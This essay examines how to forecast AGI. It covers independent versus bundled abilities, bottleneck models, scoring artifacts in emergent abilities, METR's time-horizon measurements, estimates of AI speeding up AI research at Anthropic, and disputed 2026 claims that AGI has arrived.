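The structure of intelligence matters much more if AGI requires human-level performance on every ability than if eight out of ten is enough. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage took the second approach when they listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

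The last row shows that if any one of the ten abilities would be dangerous by itself, their independence makes it more likely that at least one arrives early. People who discuss the bundle view more often cite independence as a reason to expect AGI later.

The correlation in this table describes whether a delay in one ability would mean a delay in the others, which forecasters need to know. A shortage of computer chips would probably delay both programming and robotics, while a lack of good training data for robots would delay only robotics. The correlation that researchers find between benchmarks instead compares different models' scores.

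Abilities that develop independently tend to arrive at different times. If there are ten abilities, each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and they are independent, the first arrives after about 11 months on average and the last after about nine years. If they all arrive together, the average wait is five years. So the single-quantity view implies one date, which is hard to predict, while the bundle view implies a long sequence of dates, none of which is obviously the arrival of AGI.

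The threshold view is the hardest to use for predicting a date. Most abilities would arrive soon after the decisive one, but steady progress on the others beforehand would reveal little about when the decisive one will arrive. Human evolution offers only one case to learn from. Anyone who holds this view should give a wide range of dates, with some probability on very early ones.

### When one weak ability holds back the rest

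Suppose a task requires three abilities and the chance of success is the product of their levels, much as in Kovacs and Conway's model of test items. A system with levels of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 succeeds 4.5 percent of the time. If the weakest ability rises to 0.9, the system succeeds 81 percent of the time, an eighteenfold increase. The average level rises by less than half, from 0.65 to 0.93, so anyone who followed only the average would miss the jump in success.

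But the increase need not be sudden. With the other two abilities fixed, success is about 0.9 times the level of the weakest one. If that level climbs by 0.085 a year for ten years, success rises by nearly 8 percentage points each year. A jump requires another cause, such as a sudden improvement in the weakest ability or a minimum standard among users. The first happened when a software change let GPT-6 Astra keep its earlier reasoning. In the second case, a company that needs 75 percent success would have no use for this system for nine years and would adopt it in the tenth.

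A jump on one task also doesn't imply a jump in AI as a whole. Suppose 100 tasks each have a different bottleneck, and five of the bottlenecks disappear every year for 20 years. Each task goes from 4.5 to 81 percent success in the year its bottleneck disappears, but the average rises by only about 4 percentage points a year. If all 100 tasks had the same bottleneck, the average would rise by about 77 points in one year. If 40 shared a bottleneck and the other 60 each had their own, it would rise by about 33 points in one year and about 2 in each of the others.

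A tipping point is therefore possible even if intelligence is a bundle of abilities, as long as AI lacks one ability that many valuable tasks require. Learning on the job is a good candidate, because nearly every job requires it and a model with fixed parameters can do it only as far as its notes allow.

Tools and human helpers soften these jumps. If a person supplies the missing ability at a level of 0.9, the team succeeds 81 percent of the time, perhaps years before the AI system could do so alone. When the system acquires the ability itself, the quality of the work hardly changes, but the quantity can jump. Suppose each job takes an hour of human help. A thousand helpers working eight hours a day can support at most 8,000 jobs a day, however many AI systems they have. Once the systems need no help, the number of jobs depends on the supply of computers.

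Suddenness affects what a forecaster should watch, although Reeves thinks it mostly doesn't matter. An average of many scores is a reasonable guide if bottlenecks differ from task to task. If many tasks share a bottleneck, the forecaster should measure the limiting ability directly.

### Jumps that depend on the marking

Some apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score a test. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. This seemed to show that developers could cross thresholds without warning just by building larger models.

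Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They pointed out that many of the tests gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-digit answer right with probability p^10. That is about 0.1 percent at p = 0.5, 11 percent at 0.8, 35 percent at 0.9 and 60 percent at 0.95. Steady improvement in p therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a breakthrough.

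When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking. They made image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities too by choosing similar marking schemes.

Their result makes such jumps more predictable, but the jumps still matter. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs the whole total to be right, and a total with eight of ten digits right is useless to them. The jump in usefulness is real, though a forecaster who tracked errors in single digits could have predicted it. Marking may not explain every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that some abilities appeared abruptly even with smoother marking, once a model's error in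 predicting text fell below a certain level.

### Measuring whether progress is speeding up

A similar problem affects claims about acceleration. Suppose a model's underlying ability rises by the same amount every year, and its benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve: 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. Progress would seem to speed up over the first three scores and slow down over the last three. To infer the speed of progress from such scores, a forecaster must assume a curve relating ability to scores, and the scores from a single benchmark can't show which curve is right.

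METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. As METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human professional, that the model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to the models' results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

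P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Time has a true zero and equal steps, so the time horizon looks like the scale that other measures lack. The table uses the software-task horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last three columns compare each model with the one above it.

| Model | Release | Horizon | Hours gained | Doublings gained | Months per doubling |
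|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The last step is larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but the smallest of the three when measured in doublings. It also took the least time. Both columns are correct about task length, but neither shows how much more able Opus 4.6 is than GPT-5.

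Progress looks different again when measured in a third unit, the error rate per minute. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of human-equivalent work, a horizon of 3 hours corresponds to an error rate of about 0.4 percent a minute, and a horizon of 12 hours to about 0.1 percent. A drop of only 0.3 percentage points therefore quadruples the length of the tasks that the model can do.

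*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of the tasks and shows that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty either. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this account, o1's jump from 4 to 40 minutes was a smaller improvement than it appears, and later progress looks faster by comparison.

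The estimates are also imprecise. Lee reports that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If GPT-5's horizon was exactly 3 hours, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. The long-term trend is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

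Marcus raises another objection, that success half the time isn't reliable enough for most work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the graph covers only software tasks and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 percent success. By the formula, if β is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 7 minutes. All three horizons would grow at the same rate as long as β stayed the same, so requiring higher reliability would only make the forecast date later.

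### Different horizons for different work

METR (2026) warns that horizons also differ between domains by orders of magnitude. In a preliminary comparison from 2025, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter than those for software, science questions or mathematics contests. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so computer use is a little over two years behind if both horizons double every four months, and nearly four years behind if they double every seven. If the horizon for computer use grows more slowly than the others, the delay keeps getting longer.

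METR's latest update, from November 2026, covers more of the work its original tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

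OpenAI's own figures show a similar spread. In *Research acceleration*, it reports that its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69 percent for communication and 58 percent for analysis. OpenAI also estimates in *Research acceleration* that by October 2026 its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

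The technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to dispute forecasts based on METR's graph. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from index scores are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

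Part of this gap arises because METR times programmers who have general skills but are new to the task. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of only three or four to explain. Companies also give their agents ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Naam could adjust for these only roughly. Even if he overstates the gap, his figures are closer to what a forecaster needs, because they come from the work that AI would have to take over.

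### AI research as the critical subset

A tipping point may not require most abilities. As Chalmers noted, a system far below human level overall could start an intelligence explosion if it could improve on its own design. The abilities that AI research requires could therefore matter more for predicting the timing than any general index of intelligence.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research, and released a public version of their findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main result, as quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to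 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

METR's estimate is the strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has serious weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Saying that Anthropic made two years' progress in one also assumes that a point on the index represents the same improvement now as in 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge it.

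In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If AI makes one part of the research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, overall progress doubles when the unchanged part originally took about 45 percent of the time. Even if AI then completed the first part instantly, the research as a whole would be only 2.2 times as fast as it was without AI.

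If this limit holds, progress would speed up to a steady pace rather than explode. Suppose a certain gain in ability takes a year. If every such gain makes the next one twice as fast, the waiting times are 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to less than two years however many gains there are. If the unchanged part limits the speed-up to 2.2 times, each gain takes at least about five and a half months, however able the models become.

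Some forecasters expect the first outcome soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident, because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment.

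Not everyone gives AI most of the credit for Anthropic's acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, although their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic started behind the leading companies, so much of its faster progress was catching up. OpenAI says that AI helps its own researchers unevenly and that people remain a core part of the work.

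METR and the economists may both be partly right. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The Indian Express reports that METR also found AI's contribution growing over time. An index alone can't separate these causes. Records of how much money and human work each improvement took would be more useful.

The part of research that AI hasn't sped up is probably the hardest to check. The AI-designed tests that METR's researchers rejected and the models' poor scoring of philosophical arguments both suggest this. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, though he said a fuller understanding would take much more work. If choosing what to work on is a bottleneck for most research, faster coding will bring smaller and smaller gains until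 models get better at choosing.

However, progress can be slow even when results are easy to check, if people have already found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so anyone can check an improvement by timing it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models started from an already highly optimised record and could each spend up to $10,000. The best two made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each percent, and METR estimated that even the best model was cheaper than people only for budgets below about $3,300. The test took place in July 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

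### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". The same month, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Both run companies that profit from the belief that AGI is here.

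Their earlier remarks show that whether AGI exists depends on how it is defined. According to R&D World, Huang said earlier in the year that AGI already existed, by which he meant an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build NVIDIA. At the time, Brockman considered himself "70 to 80%" of the way there and expected AGI to remain jagged, but with a high minimum level on almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

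Other researchers disagreed with the claim for opposite reasons. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats how well they did those tasks as a separate matter. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it became a business term, thinks it hasn't arrived, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. Marcus replied to Huang with the ten tasks that he and Brundage had proposed.

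These people mostly agree about what Astra can do, but they disagree about whether generality means breadth, efficient learning, originality or success at a certain number of tasks. More test results would settle that question only for those who named a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, doubts that there will be an AGI moment. In February 2026 he said that if AI stays jagged, it will be extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in others, so the idea of reaching human level is meaningless. Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* also quotes his warning that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. As in the last row of the table of ten abilities, a government that waits for all ten before it acts could be many years too late for the first.

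### Forecasting specific abilities

Some forecasters have replaced AGI with a narrower target. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in his 2021 essay *Forecasting Transformative AI* when AI would be able to automate all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Such AI wouldn't have to match people at everything, but he thought it would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

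Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also avoids the term AGI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes "powerful AI" by listing what it can do. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use everything a remote worker can use, works for days or weeks without help, and runs in millions of copies. This description is more precise than the term AGI, but its requirements might be met years apart. Models already met some of them in 2026, and the essay gives no rule for classifying a system that meets all but one.

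Predicting even one narrow ability requires a clear test for it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research, and it discussed the risk in an August 2026 report. METR, which had access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Evidently, people with access to the same internal data can still be unsure whether a specific ability has arrived.

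The best targets to forecast are observable and matter in themselves. Examples include the share of research projects that AI completes without human corrections and the number of human hours behind each new model. A forecaster can estimate each one separately, note which bottlenecks they share, and work out the chance of any combination. People with different views of intelligence can use the same list and disagree only about how strongly the targets are correlated.

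Specific forecasts can be badly wrong, but the error can be easy to identify. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under roughly 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that she had started from a model with a horizon of about five hours. By March 5, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, so she found out within seven weeks that her forecast was too cautious. Someone who had predicted AGI by September 2026 would still be arguing about whether the prediction had come true.
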